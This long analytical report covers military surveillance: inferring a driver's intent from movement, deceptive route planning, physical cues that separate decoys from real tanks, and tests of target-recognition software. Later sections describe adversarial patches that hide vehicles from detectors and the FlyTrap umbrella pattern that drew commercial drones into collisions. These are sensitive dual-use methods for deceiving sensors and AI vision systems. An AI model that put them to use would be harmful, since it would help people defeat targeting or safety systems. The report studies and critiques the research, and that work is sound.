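Nobody watching a road would seriously propose the perverse driver as an explanation, but ruling him out requires an assumption about how people plan. If this argument is right, that assumption cannot come from observation alone. Intent may still be readable once someone supplies the assumption. A developer who claims that software learned to read intent purely from footage has built in such an assumption somewhere, perhaps without noticing.

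People also act on what they believe, which may be false. Baker and colleagues, like Ramírez and Geffner, assume in their programs that the person knows the layout. If the driver believes the direct road to the market is closed, he doesn't think he is taking a detour, and the factor of 7.4 is no longer justified. If soldiers put up the checkpoint that morning, he may not know about it. Habits cause errors too. Armstrong and Mindermann report from earlier work that methods treating every departure from the most efficient route as random error make mistakes when the same departure recurs. A man might, for example, always avoid the street where he was once robbed.

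### When intentions are readable

People nevertheless read one another's intentions all day, often correctly. According to Liu and Spelke (2017), accounts of everyday psychology have long included the principle that others seek rewards and avoid costs. By the age of five, children use this principle to attribute beliefs and desires to others. People's success at reading intentions appears to conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but they explain that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation.

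Baker and colleagues measured how systematically people infer goals from movement. Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one goal. When the alien went around the wall instead, people thought that goal less likely, since an alien heading there would have used the gap. The best model of these judgements combined this reasoning with the assumption that the alien might occasionally change goals. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, but a crude rule based only on the latest step reached 0.97.

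Those figures measure how well the models predicted people's guesses, not how often anyone would guess a real stranger's intentions correctly. The participants also had help an analyst lacks, because the experimenters told them the alien was pursuing a goal and marked the possible goals on the screen.

Records of earlier trips can provide some of that help. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people several trips by the same alien. When trips from different starting points all bent towards the same spot, people became more confident that the alien meant to go there. They give the example of someone who passes the same place on the way home whether they set out from work, from the doctor's or from a meeting elsewhere. One detour could be chance, but several from different directions are hard to explain without a reason for the stop. Ten separate trips are much better evidence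 than a video of one trip that is ten times as long. But even when the trips show where a person wants to go, they don't show what the person wants to do there.

Intent is easiest to read when only a few goals are plausible and each requires different actions. Two people carrying a third on a stretcher towards an ambulance are almost certainly trying to get that person medical care. The observer also needs to know roughly what the people know and how common each goal is in that place, and needs reason to think that nobody is staging their behaviour. A checkpoint on a busy road may meet none of these conditions.

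Reading intention also depends on shared background. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A drone crew watching a country where none of them has lived probably shares fewer assumptions with the people on the screen than those people's neighbours do. Watching the same street for weeks, or working with a colleague who grew up nearby, can make up part of the difference.

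Evidence from outside the video can make a confident judgement reasonable. If an intercepted phone call raises the chance that this car will attack to 50%, the same path raises it to 88%. Most of that confidence comes from the call, so an assessment that credited the video classifier would mislead readers about what the classifier can establish about the next car.

### When people act to mislead

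The discussion so far has assumed that the driver doesn't care what the observer thinks. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* looks for routes that deceive an observer who uses inverse planning for as long as possible. In their example, a convoy is taking an important passenger to one of five destinations, and an enemy is waiting to learn which one before sending an assassin. A point on the route is deceptive if the observer rates some other destination at least as likely as the real one. After the "last deceptive point", the observer rates the real destination most likely until the convoy arrives.

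Deception of this kind has a limit, because close enough to the real destination every route gives it away. For two destinations, the distance at which this happens is at least

½ × (distance between the destinations + start to the real one − start to the false one)

If two possible destinations are each 30 minutes from the start and 10 minutes apart, an observer who relies on this method might have the right answer only for the last 5 minutes of the journey.

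Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of route on 50 problems built from video-game maps, with three false destinations in each. Routes that went to a false destination first were 74% longer on average than the shortest possible route, while the shortest fully deceptive routes were 15% longer. Both kinds deceived the observer at every point tested before the limit. The search for the second kind guaranteed this by discarding every position where the observer would have been right, so the small added length of those routes is the more informative result.

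The shortest routes often misled the observer too, although nobody had designed them to deceive. A tenth of the way to the limit, 78% of them were deceptive in the paper's sense, and just before the limit 12% still were. An observer can therefore be wrong until late in a journey even when the traveller is hiding nothing.

This observer was naive, in that it did not account for possible deception. Masters and Sardina think that is reasonable for a first encounter but expect an observer to adapt over repeated encounters. Dragan and colleagues found some support for this in experiments with robots, where the motion that deceived people best once stopped being effective when the robot had to deceive them repeatedly. Masters and Sardina also expect a human to become suspicious when a traveller reaches a supposed destination and keeps going, which their automated observer would not.

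People can think of such tricks without training. Dragan and colleagues asked six members of the public to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. In about two-thirds of cases, they exaggerated the movement towards the wrong goal. This is also the most effective approach in the researchers' model, because it makes the observer confident in the wrong answer. Other participants switched between goals or kept the path ambiguous.

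A more suspicious observer avoids some of these mistakes but has less evidence to use. If attackers drive exactly as market-goers do, the path is equally likely under both explanations, and the probability of an attack stays at 1%. Masters and Sardina cite the game theorist João Hespanha's point that an observer who doesn't know what to believe must decide as though they had observed nothing. They also describe an experiment in which drones scouting a road also flew over every other road that could carry military traffic, so the defender couldn't tell from watching them which route mattered.

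Observers can sometimes intervene as well as watch. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, point out that earlier methods for planning deceptive routes don't apply when the observer can get in the traveller's way. Soldiers at a checkpoint, for example, can close a lane or signal a car to stop, and the driver's response is new evidence. That evidence can be ambiguous, since a driver who fails to stop may not have seen the signal.

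### A ranked list of explanations

At best, a system working from video could give its user a ranked list of explanations with the assumptions attached. For the driver near the checkpoint, the list might look like this:

| Explanation | 1 attacker in 100, β = 1 | 10 attackers in 100, β = 1 | 1 attacker in 100, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going home through the checkpoint | 63% | 48% | 40% |
| Going to market | 34% | 26% | 58% |
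| Attacking the checkpoint | 3% | 26% | 2% |

The first and third columns use the mix of drivers given earlier, and the second uses 10 attackers, 18 people going home and 72 going to market. All three columns are for the same six minutes of driving. The most likely explanation changes with β, and the probability of an attack varies about thirteenfold across them, though attack is never the most likely explanation.

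An analyst can dispute each of these percentages, which is the advantage of such a list over the single word "hostile". The analyst might know that there is no market that day, or that most drivers on that road are in a hurry. But the list cannot include an explanation that nobody entered. A man rushing his wife to a clinic beyond the checkpoint would appear in it as someone going home, going to market or attacking.

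## Physical cues that separate a decoy from the real object

Sensors can measure how tall a tank-shaped object is, how warm it is and how its surface reflects light, but they cannot measure a driver's intention. How well each physical cue separates a decoy from a real tank depends on the sensor and on how well the decoy's maker has copied that cue.

### Outline and fine detail

The amount of detail in a picture limits what anyone can conclude from it. In 1958, John Johnson presented experiments linking an observer's success to the number of line pairs a device could resolve across the target. A line pair is one dark line next to one light line, and a digital camera needs at least two pixels to record it. Johnson usually counted across the target's smallest dimension, which for a combat vehicle was its height. Leachtenauer gives a later version of the Johnson criteria, in which each number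 is the count of line pairs at which observers succeed half the time. The last two columns of the table below apply these criteria to a tank 2.4 m tall, seen from the side.

| Task | What the observer can name | Line pairs | Pixels across the height | Largest useful pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A military vehicle | 1.0 | 2 | 1.2 m |
| Recognition | Tank, personnel carrier or truck | 4.0 | 8 | 30 cm |
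| Identification | The model | 6.4 | 13 | 19 cm |

A 90% success rate takes 1.75 times as many line pairs, or about 11 for identification. That multiplier depends on the curve researchers fit to the data, and one alternative Leachtenauer lists gives 3.56. Predictions for a single vehicle can also be far off. With one program built on a standard night-vision model, the observed recognition range was 0.9 to 3.6 times the predicted range.

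The Johnson criteria stop at identifying the model, and a good replica already has the features that identify it. The flaws that give it away are smaller, such as a seam, a wrinkle or a painted-on hatch. Suppose the only visible flaw is a seam 2 cm wide. Putting one line pair across the seam requires pixels of 1 cm, which means 120 line pairs across the tank's height, almost 19 times the number needed for identification. A cruder decoy would need far fewer, so there can be no fixed Johnson number for recognizing a replica.

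A decoy maker has to copy only the details that the other side's cameras can resolve at their usual distance. A crude inflatable may fool a drone at 3,000 m but not one at 50 m. Robitaille repeats an account of a 1987 NATO exercise in which a decoy built to imitate several signatures misled a helicopter pilot from 200 m. This is only one case, but it suggests that decoys can work even at fairly close range.

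### Shadow and three-dimensional shape

A flat picture of a tank can have a perfect outline from directly above, but it has no height, so it casts almost no shadow. On level ground, the length of a shadow is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. With the sun at 40°, a tank 2.4 m tall casts a shadow 2.9 m long, or 29 pixels at 10 cm per pixel. An analyst who knows the time and place can calculate an object's height from its shadow.

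Estimating height from a shadow requires direct sun, fairly even ground and a picture sharp enough to show where the shadow ends. A drone can also estimate height by filming from several angles, since the top of a tall object shifts against the ground as the camera moves. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, measures height directly and works at night.

All three methods expose flat decoys. They are much less effective against an inflatable or wooden copy with the right dimensions, which casts nearly the right shadow and returns laser pulses from nearly the right height. The methods could still reveal a sagging gun barrel or a bulging side if the flaw is larger than the sensor's measurement error. There seems to be no public lidar comparison of a dummy vehicle with a real one.

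### Heat and how it changes

A recently driven tank is hot around the engine, exhaust and tracks. A thermal imager can record that pattern, though it measures infrared radiation, not temperature. Metals typically emit only 5% to 30% as much radiation as an ideal emitter at the same temperature, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In one scene from the paper's drone footage of camouflaged scale-model vehicles, the thermal detector missed a metal tank entirely. Paint usually increases the radiation a metal surface emits, so two vehicles at the same temperature can look different because of their coatings.

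How fast an object cools is harder to copy than how warm it is. Heating one square metre of a plate by one degree takes an amount of energy equal to its density × heat capacity × thickness. If h is the heat that the same square metre loses each second for every degree it is above the air, then

cooling time ≈ density × heat capacity × thickness ÷ h

After one cooling time, 37% of the plate's extra warmth is left. The table uses an h of 20 W/m²K, a plausible value for a surface outdoors in light wind.

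| Surface | Density (kg/m³) | Heat capacity (J/kg·K) | Thickness | Cooling time | Extra warmth left after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 7,850 | 480 | 10 mm | 31 minutes | 73% |
| Plastic fabric | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1 mm | 1 minute | Under 0.01% |

If the sun warms both surfaces to 15 °C above the air and then goes behind a cloud, the steel is still about 11 °C warmer than the air ten minutes later, while the fabric has cooled to air temperature. By the same formula, armour 100 mm thick has a cooling time of about five hours and plywood 20 mm thick has one of roughly a quarter of an hour, although the plywood's surface would cool sooner because wood conducts heat so poorly. The cue is therefore much more useful for detecting inflatables than wooden decoys.

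A stronger wind shortens all these times but barely changes the ratio between steel and fabric. To use the cue, a drone has to watch through a change in sun or wind, or come back after one, because a single pass records only how warm the object is at that moment. Even that temperature can be hard to interpret. *Thermal Imagery Spectral Analysis* (Collins, Olsen and Hackwell, 1997) examined thermal images of a test site in the Arizona desert, taken at ten in the morning. The ground was already hot enough to make almost every target stand out, but the tanks looked much like the bushes.

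A heater can hide the simplest sign of an inflatable decoy, that it is no warmer than the air. With a heat transfer coefficient (h) of 20 W/m²K, keeping a square metre of fabric 10 °C above the air takes 200 watts, and the fabric stays warm for as long as the power lasts. But the fabric is still light, so its temperature changes quickly with the wind. If a gust doubles h, the fabric drops from 10 °C to about 5 °C above the air within two minutes. An unheated steel plate that started equally warm would still be almost 9 °C above the air after the same time.

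How fast a heated decoy warms or cools could in principle expose it, even if its average temperature is right. This is based on a calculation for an idealised plate, and nobody appears to have published measurements from a real decoy. Robitaille writes that decoys often fail to produce heat that is consistent or dynamic enough to deceive advanced thermal sensors, but also gives no measurements. The makers' claims need the same caution, because a built-in heat source doesn't establish that a decoy has a tank's heat pattern or that the pattern changes as a tank's would.

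### Polarisation

Light becomes partly polarised when it reflects from a smooth surface, meaning that its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others. The effect depends on the material, the texture and the viewing angle. A polarisation camera records the brightness of each spot through filters set at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and software calculates the degree of polarisation:

√((I₀ − I₉₀)² + (I₄₅ − I₁₃₅)²) ÷ (I₀ + I₉₀)

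If the four readings are 60, 50, 40 and 50, the result is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%.

Man-made objects affect polarisation differently from natural backgrounds (Lavigne, Breton and colleagues, 2011, *Target discrimination of man-made objects using passive polarimetric signatures*). Polarisation can also help when an object is as warm as its background and fades from an ordinary thermal image. Felton, Gurton and colleagues, in *Comparison of the Inversion Periods*, recorded ordinary and polarimetric thermal images over several days to compare when objects fade from each. This cue helps find camouflaged vehicles, but a decoy is also man-made, so to reject it the camera has to distinguish steel from wood or plastic.

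El-Saba (2005), in *Potential application of visible passive imaging polarimetry*, compared a steel target with wooden, ceramic and cardboard decoys that had the same paint type, colour and surface structure, and concluded that polarisation could potentially be used to tell them apart. El-Saba and Sakla (2010), in *Linear high-boost fusion of Stokes vector imagery for effective discrimination and recognition*, set up a laboratory scene with sand, rocks and vegetation, and placed one target among three decoys that differed from it only in material. Blending ordinary and polarised images, with more weight on the polarised ones, improved the scores of a program that searched the scene for the target.

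Both results are encouraging but a little puzzling, because visible light reflected from opaque paint never reaches the steel underneath. Small differences in how paint settles on steel and on cardboard might explain the effect, in which case dust, rain or another coat might remove it. A better matching score is also not an error rate, and a test with one target and three decoys is too small to give a reliable one. Developers of polarisation instruments, who think the technique promising, acknowledge in Electronic Military & Defense Annual Resource that large enough datasets are lacking and that gains in the laboratory have not generally carried over to the field.

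### Spectral response

A hyperspectral camera divides light into many narrow bands, often more than a hundred, to record a spectrum for every pixel. Two green surfaces that look identical to the eye may differ in the infrared. Skralan's presentation from Belgium's military university includes distinguishing real targets from decoys in its list of uses for these cameras. The drawbacks on the same slide include cost, data volume, atmospheric effects and limited penetration depth.

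*The Utility of Hyperspectral Data* (Bergman, 1996) is the most direct public comparison of real and dummy vehicles. Bergman used August 1995 images from a 210-band camera about 1,500 m above a test range in Maryland, where three real Humvees and two inflatable ones stood in the open on grass. He took four pixels from each and searched the scene for matching spectra.

One of Bergman's two methods treats each spectrum as an arrow in a space with one dimension per band and measures the angle between two arrows. The angle between a surface that reflects 10% in one band and 30% in another and a surface that reflects 20% and 60% is zero, so overall brightness doesn't matter. A surface that reflects 10% and 20% is about 0.14 radians from both. Bergman counted anything within 0.1 radians as a match.

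With both methods, searches for a real Humvee never picked out an inflatable one, and searches for an inflatable never picked out a real Humvee. But the real Humvees' spectra also matched American M1 tanks. With the other method, which suppresses the background and highlights what is left, the spectrum of one inflatable matched three real T-72s. Bergman concluded that the signature came from the paint, not the vehicle.

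Bergman's test is weaker evidence than "never confused" suggests. One inflatable would not stay inflated, and he called its data suspect. The other had desert colours, whereas all three real Humvees had woodland paint, so the camera may have distinguished the colour schemes as much as the materials. The reference spectra also came from the same image that he searched, so the software did not have to handle changes in light or weather. A decoy with the same paint as the real vehicle would be a harder test, and Bergman recommended trying decoys of other materials and studying the paints in a laboratory.

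Variation within a single vehicle makes matching harder still. The desert decoy's average spectrum had a correlation of 0.97 with that of one real Humvee, while two pixels of that Humvee had a correlation of only 0.86 with each other. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because averaging smooths out differences. *Identifying vehicles with VNIR-SWIR hyperspectral imagery* (Adler-Golden and Sundberg, 2017), a study of ordinary cars in images taken hours apart, explains that shiny surfaces, mixed materials and changing light can all alter a vehicle's spectrum considerably.

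Collins and colleagues did similar work with thermal radiation in 128 bands. Their desert site had five real T-72s, along with camouflage samples, helicopter decoys and a fake bomb crater. Some of the decoy materials stood out clearly from the tanks, but the site had no dummy tanks, so the test could not show whether the camera could be used to distinguish a dummy tank from a real one. The angle method clearly identified four of the five tanks, but only 7 of 60 pixels matched on the fifth.

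### Movement, and the evidence from flares

A moving tank rocks on its suspension, turns its tracks and throws up dust. Seeing this requires continuous video detailed enough to show the parts moving relative to each other. An inflatable may instead sway in the wind. Stillness is weak evidence of a decoy, because crews park real tanks for hours, and motion becomes weaker evidence of a real tank if the other side has robotic decoys like those Robitaille describes. No public study seems to have measured how well movement separates real vehicles from dummies on the ground.

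A related problem arises in the air when an aircraft drops flares to draw off a heat-seeking missile and the missile's seeker has to keep following the aircraft. A flare separates from the aircraft and slows down, which the seeker's software can use to tell the two apart. Zhang and Li (2022) linked features across space and time and reported a recognition rate of 94% with infrared decoys present, 3% higher than a method that ignored change over time. *Air Target Recognition Algorithm based on Mixed Depth Features* reports 92.29% with a classifier that has a separate class for moments when aircraft and flare merge in the image. Other work on simulated images gives figures from about 82% to 94%.

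These percentages can hide the number that matters for decoys. *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) used simulated engagements with 24,465 flare images and defined its recognition rate as

aircraft correctly recognised ÷ (all aircraft + flares mistaken for aircraft)

Suppose a test has 1,000 images of aircraft. A program that recognises 950 of them but mistakes 50 flares for aircraft scores 950 ÷ 1,050, or 90.5%. A program that recognises 905 and mistakes no flares for aircraft gets the same score. The score also doesn't show how many flares were in the test.

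Even a perfect result against flares would carry over poorly to dummy tanks. A flare works by being hot for a few seconds, and it needn't be shaped like an aircraft. A dummy tank copies the shape of a real one and stays still, so the software can't track it separating from the target as it can with a flare.

### Ground traces and surroundings

A T-72 weighs more than 40 tonnes and leaves tracks in soft ground, while a few people can carry an inflatable decoy into place without making vehicle tracks. Tracks were easy to see in the Arizona images because the tanks had disturbed the dark mineral coating on the desert stones, which changed the thermal spectrum of the surface. Collins and colleagues could map the tracks from the air with ground pixels about 75 cm wide. An ordinary camera may also show tracks if the light is low and the ground is soft.

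Missing tracks suggest a decoy if the ground is soft and nobody has had time to rake it. On rock, tarmac or frozen soil, a real tank may leave little trace. Tracks that lead up to an object are weaker evidence, since they show only that something heavy once drove there. That vehicle may have left, and the other side may have driven it there to lay tracks for a decoy. Software can also mistake disturbed ground for a vehicle. At a second site in Arizona, the program labelled a patch of disturbed sand as a T-72 or T-80 because no other spectrum in its library was a closer match.

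An object's surroundings can also help reveal whether it is a decoy. Working units need a regular flow of fuel, food, ammunition and people. Robitaille mentions that Serbian forces in 1999 made some of their decoy bridges less believable by placing them where there were no roads. Observers need a wide view and repeated coverage over days more than fine resolution to use this cue. An opponent can stage the activity with trucks, mannequins or the cheap radio emitters already described, but has to keep it up for as long as somebody might be watching. That probably makes surroundings one of the more difficult cues to fake well. They are also among the hardest to represent in a test set, and there seem to be no published error rates for them.

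### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines the output of several sensors into one classification. Engineers can merge the raw images, merge the features that a network extracts from them, or classify the object separately from each sensor's data and combine the results. As the probability calculation showed, the gain is small if the same decoys fool every sensor.

Wang, Lin and colleagues took the third route with their scale models. They collected 3,726 image sets covering five classes: a metal tank, a plastic tank, a metal missile vehicle, a plastic missile vehicle and a jeep. They trained on four-fifths of the sets and tested on the rest. Their program accepts a target if at least two sensors indicate the same class in the same place, or if one sensor's score exceeds 0.75.

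| Sensor | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 77 | 92% | 62% |
| Thermal infrared | 73 | 87% | 52% |
| Spectral (near infrared) | 76 | 92% | 59% |
| All three, by vote | 83 | 90% | 70% |

Voting detected more of the models than any single sensor. It did not improve precision over the polarisation or spectral camera, although the paper presents fewer false alarms as a main benefit. A separate run with the polarisation camera gave a precision of 88%, so differences of a few percentage points may not be meaningful.

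Precision here also does not measure resistance to decoys. "Plastic tank" was one of the classes the program was meant to find, so finding one counted as a success. Labeling a plastic tank as metal would have counted as an error, but the published figures do not separate that error from the others. The test objects were also small models without engines. The researchers acknowledge that a gap remains between scale models and real deployments, and they plan to test real camouflaged targets.

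In its 2023 fact sheet *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory makes the much bolder claim that fusion "reduces false alarms from target decoys" and increases the identification of real targets. The system it describes combines daylight, infrared, radar and hyperspectral images, and uses both machine learning and comparison with computer models of the targets.

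The fact sheet outlines three experiments, all about lighting:

- With synthetic images, classifiers did poorly in lighting they had never seen, and a few examples from each kind of lighting helped a lot.
- Combining near-infrared and mid-infrared images, again synthetic, beat either alone in several lighting conditions. The mid-infrared helped at night, and the near-infrared helped in the early morning, when targets blend into the background in the mid-infrared.
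- Images of scale models showed that better computer models of the targets improved recognition at several times of day.

A chart credited to the defence company BAE compares detection with one sensor and with several, but the fact sheet doesn't report a test on decoys. It doesn't give the kinds or number of decoys, whether they had heaters, or how many passed as real before and after fusion. The Air Force Research Laboratory may have such results and keep them secret because they would help an opponent build better decoys. The claim is plausible, at least for simple decoys that copy only shape and colour, but it was published without evidence that an outsider could examine.

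The public research as a whole has the same gap. Apparently no open study has compared realistic, heated, full-size decoys with real vehicles and reported how often each was mistaken for the other. Bergman's test comes closest, but it used only five vehicles, and one of them, an inflatable Humvee, kept losing air.

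## Controlled tests of target recognition, with and without deception

Bergman used five Humvees to test whether a camera records a difference between a real vehicle and a dummy. Recognition software also has to find the object in the picture and label it correctly, and it can fail at either task even without deception. Researchers have tested such software on thousands of images, which show ordinary vehicles, camouflaged vehicles, or patterns designed to mislead a particular program.

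### Tests without deception

The European research project STORE filmed people and vehicles at a French military site and at a test facility near Kongsberg, Norway. Its partners, which include research institutes and arms companies, tested freely downloadable detectors on 3,316 frames from 80 of these videos. They presented the results in May 2026 as *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The frames show 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles, from T-72 tanks to ordinary cars, and trees or rain partly hide some of them. Only the partners have the images, so the developers of public models can't have trained on them.

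The team tested eight families of detector, six of them versions of YOLO, a widely used series of fast detectors, and counted only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". The highest mAP at the conventional overlap requirement of 0.5 (AP@0.5) was 29.3 out of 100.

A stricter measure, AP@0.5:0.95, averages the score over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. The best overall score was 15.9. The best score was 58.9 for objects larger than 96 × 96 pixels and 8.1 for objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. No model scored above 10 on small objects filmed from the air, a common view for a surveillance drone.

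The stricter measure can penalise errors that wouldn't matter to a drone crew. The annotators drew each box around the whole tank, including the gun barrel, but the detectors sometimes left the barrel out. A T-72 is about 9.5 m long with its gun pointing forward and 6.9 m without it. Seen from the side, a box that stops at the hull covers about 73% of the correct box. It counts as a correct detection at the five overlap thresholds up to 0.70, and as both a missed target and a false alarm at the other five. But it passes easily at 0.5, so missing barrels probably explain little of the low AP@0.5.

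The team also trained each detector further on VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage from Chinese cities. The table shows AP@0.5 for three of the detectors before and after this training.

| Detector | From the air, before | From the air, after | From the ground, before | From the ground, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, larger version | 18.7 | 25.8 | 29.7 | 21.9 |
| RT-DETR, smaller version | 17.5 | 27.1 | 26.9 | 18.9 |
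| YOLO11 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 10.6 |

Training on civilian drone footage improved the detectors' performance on aerial frames, even though the footage contains no tanks, but worsened it on ground-level frames. All the aerial frames came from France and all the ground-level ones from Norway, so the test can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location or weather.

None of these detectors was trained for military use, so their scores are best read as a minimum for systems trained on the right images. The researchers concluded that such training is still crucial, but the test doesn't show how much it would raise the scores. Because tanks and cars were merged into one class, a person would still have to decide which vehicles were military even if a detector scored perfectly.

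In another study from the same project, *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find drones in thermal images of the sky. Real thermal images are scarce, so they generated 20,000 artificial ones. Detectors trained only on the artificial images did poorly on real ones, but adding about 100 real images to the training data improved them substantially.

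Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the system the American military uses to find objects in surveillance imagery. In snow, Maven's figure fell to around 30% or lower. These figures may not reflect current performance, since developers have had more than two years to retrain the software. Calculating precision would also require a count of false targets. The drop in snow is still a useful example of domain shift that no opponent caused.

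### Camouflage

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, measured how much camouflage harms a detector trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles. The team trained the detector on 360 photographs, 24 for each of 15 vehicle types, and tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles collected from the web. The mAP, averaged over the stricter overlap requirements, fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

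The researchers then used an image-editing model to add camouflage to the training photographs, and retrained the detector on a mix of one-quarter edited and three-quarters original images. For comparison, they trained another version with plain black bars drawn over the vehicles instead of camouflage.

| Test photographs | No camouflage in training | Black bars in training | Artificial camouflage in training |
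|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflaged | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Training with artificial camouflage recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost, or 44%, without harming performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Training with the black bars recovered 5.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to recognise partly hidden vehicles, regardless of what hides them.

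The extra training didn't help with multi-spectral camouflage, a covering that changes the vehicle's surface but leaves its outline largely intact. The score fell by 4.5 points, though it varied by about that much between training runs. The researchers say the image-editing model reproduced this camouflage poorly, probably because its training data included few pictures of it.

These photographs are mainly close-ups taken from the ground with the vehicle clearly visible, and in that respect they are easier than most drone video. The test used a single detector and covered only seven of the 15 types, only four of them with multi-spectral camouflage. The fall could be much larger or smaller for a vehicle 20 pixels long seen from above.

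Every photograph in the test shows a real vehicle, so the test couldn't measure how often the detector mistakes decoys for real ones. The retraining might make that error more common. A detector that has learned to identify a tank from the parts visible through netting needs less evidence to report a tank, so a decoy maker would have fewer parts to copy. Measuring this effect would require tests with decoys, some of them under netting.

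### Patterns designed to mislead a detector

Neural networks can respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Researchers exploit this by having a computer adjust a pattern until the network's score for an object drops. This pattern, called an adversarial patch, may cover only a small part of the object. Most patches designed for aerial images are a form of camouflage, meant to make software overlook a real object.

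Results depend heavily on whether the test is digital or physical and on how much the attacker knows about the network. In a digital test, researchers paste the patch into a stored image, while in a physical test they print it, put it in place and film it. The attacker may have full knowledge of the network, including its internal settings, or none. A digital test with full knowledge is the easiest case for the attacker.

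Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, worked under those easiest conditions, with aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images. To their knowledge, the patch was the first of its kind for objects seen from the air. They were concerned mainly because an operator checking the results after detection can reject a false target but never gets to review an aircraft that the software has missed.

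The tests compared each patch with a patch of random noise the same size, because covering part of an aircraft with any pattern makes it harder to detect. The scores are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Patch on the aircraft | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large | 52.3 | 5.6 |

The large patch had a greater effect, but about half of that effect came from covering the aircraft. Nearly all of the small patch's effect came from its pattern. Adhikari and colleagues counted whatever the detector had found in the untouched images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100 by definition. The scores therefore measure how much the patch changed the detector's output, not how accurate the detector was to begin with.

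Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, thought that armed forces were unlikely to use conspicuous adversarial patches, so they made some that stood out less. Their patches lowered the detector's score for aircraft from 99.99 to 6.71, while a plain white patch lowered it only to 68.64. But they used only five photographs and computed a separate patch for each. A real aircraft's appearance on camera keeps changing, so this is weak evidence about what would happen in flight.

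Neither study printed its patches. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) noted that researchers had tested several other aerial patches only digitally. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, partly because other researchers had used printed patterns to hide people from detectors.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested the same patches digitally and physically on cars seen from above, with full knowledge of the detector. In the digital tests, patches around the car worked best, reducing the detector's score for the presence of an object by an average of 85.5%. In the physical tests, a patch on the roof worked best, probably because the camera could see it more consistently. It reduced the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. The researchers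 simulated weather while computing the patches to try to make them more robust, but this did not necessarily help.

The patches ranked differently outdoors than in digital tests, even though the researchers had full knowledge of the detector and printed the patches themselves. Digital results are therefore a poor guide to which patch will work outdoors, and an even poorer guide to how well it will work.

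Whether a lower score leads to a missed target also depends on the system's reporting threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9, the roof patch would lower its score to between about 0.18 and 0.31. A system that reports everything above 0.5 would miss the car, while one with a threshold of 0.1 would still report it, along with many more false targets.

### FlyTrap, a test against flying drones

Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The tracking software draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the software shrinks the box by mistake, the drone flies closer, as though the person had moved away.

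In *FlyTrap*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) caused this mistake with a pattern printed on an umbrella. They ran physical tests both with full knowledge of the tracking software and with none, so the results show how much that knowledge matters.

In the full-knowledge trials, the umbrella always brought the drone within 9 m. This result is weaker than it sounds because the seven starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 m, so some trials began inside the limit. For safety, a person also carried the drone forwards by hand until the box returned to its original size. The tests with a 0.5 m limit are more informative. Patterns designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached met that limit in every trial against the two tracking programs they were tried on, while simpler patterns never did.

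The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they had not been able to inspect, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 6 flights and within 6 m in 3; no collisions |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Collided in 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Collided in 8 flights |

These failures occurred in products on sale and were found without inside knowledge. The rates are imprecise because six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern came from the simpler method and happened to look like a standing person.

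The umbrella that worked against unknown software was, in effect, a picture of a smaller person held in front of the real one, which connects the experiment to decoys. Xie and colleagues also tried patterns computed for one tracking program on others, scoring success in individual frames from 0 to 100. The simpler patterns averaged 13.1 and the more advanced ones 4.0. The researchers suggest that the umbrella worked better because of the human shape. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network may do nothing to another, whereas most programs that follow people will respond to something shaped like a person.

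Ordinary photographs of people, printed at the best size, also misled the tracking programs. They scored 36.0 on average, compared with 33.9 for the simpler patterns and 53.6 for the advanced ones, which were tested here on the programs they had been computed for. When both the person and the place were new, the photographs scored 12.6 and the advanced patterns 34.0. Computing a pattern therefore gave a clear advantage, but only against a known program.

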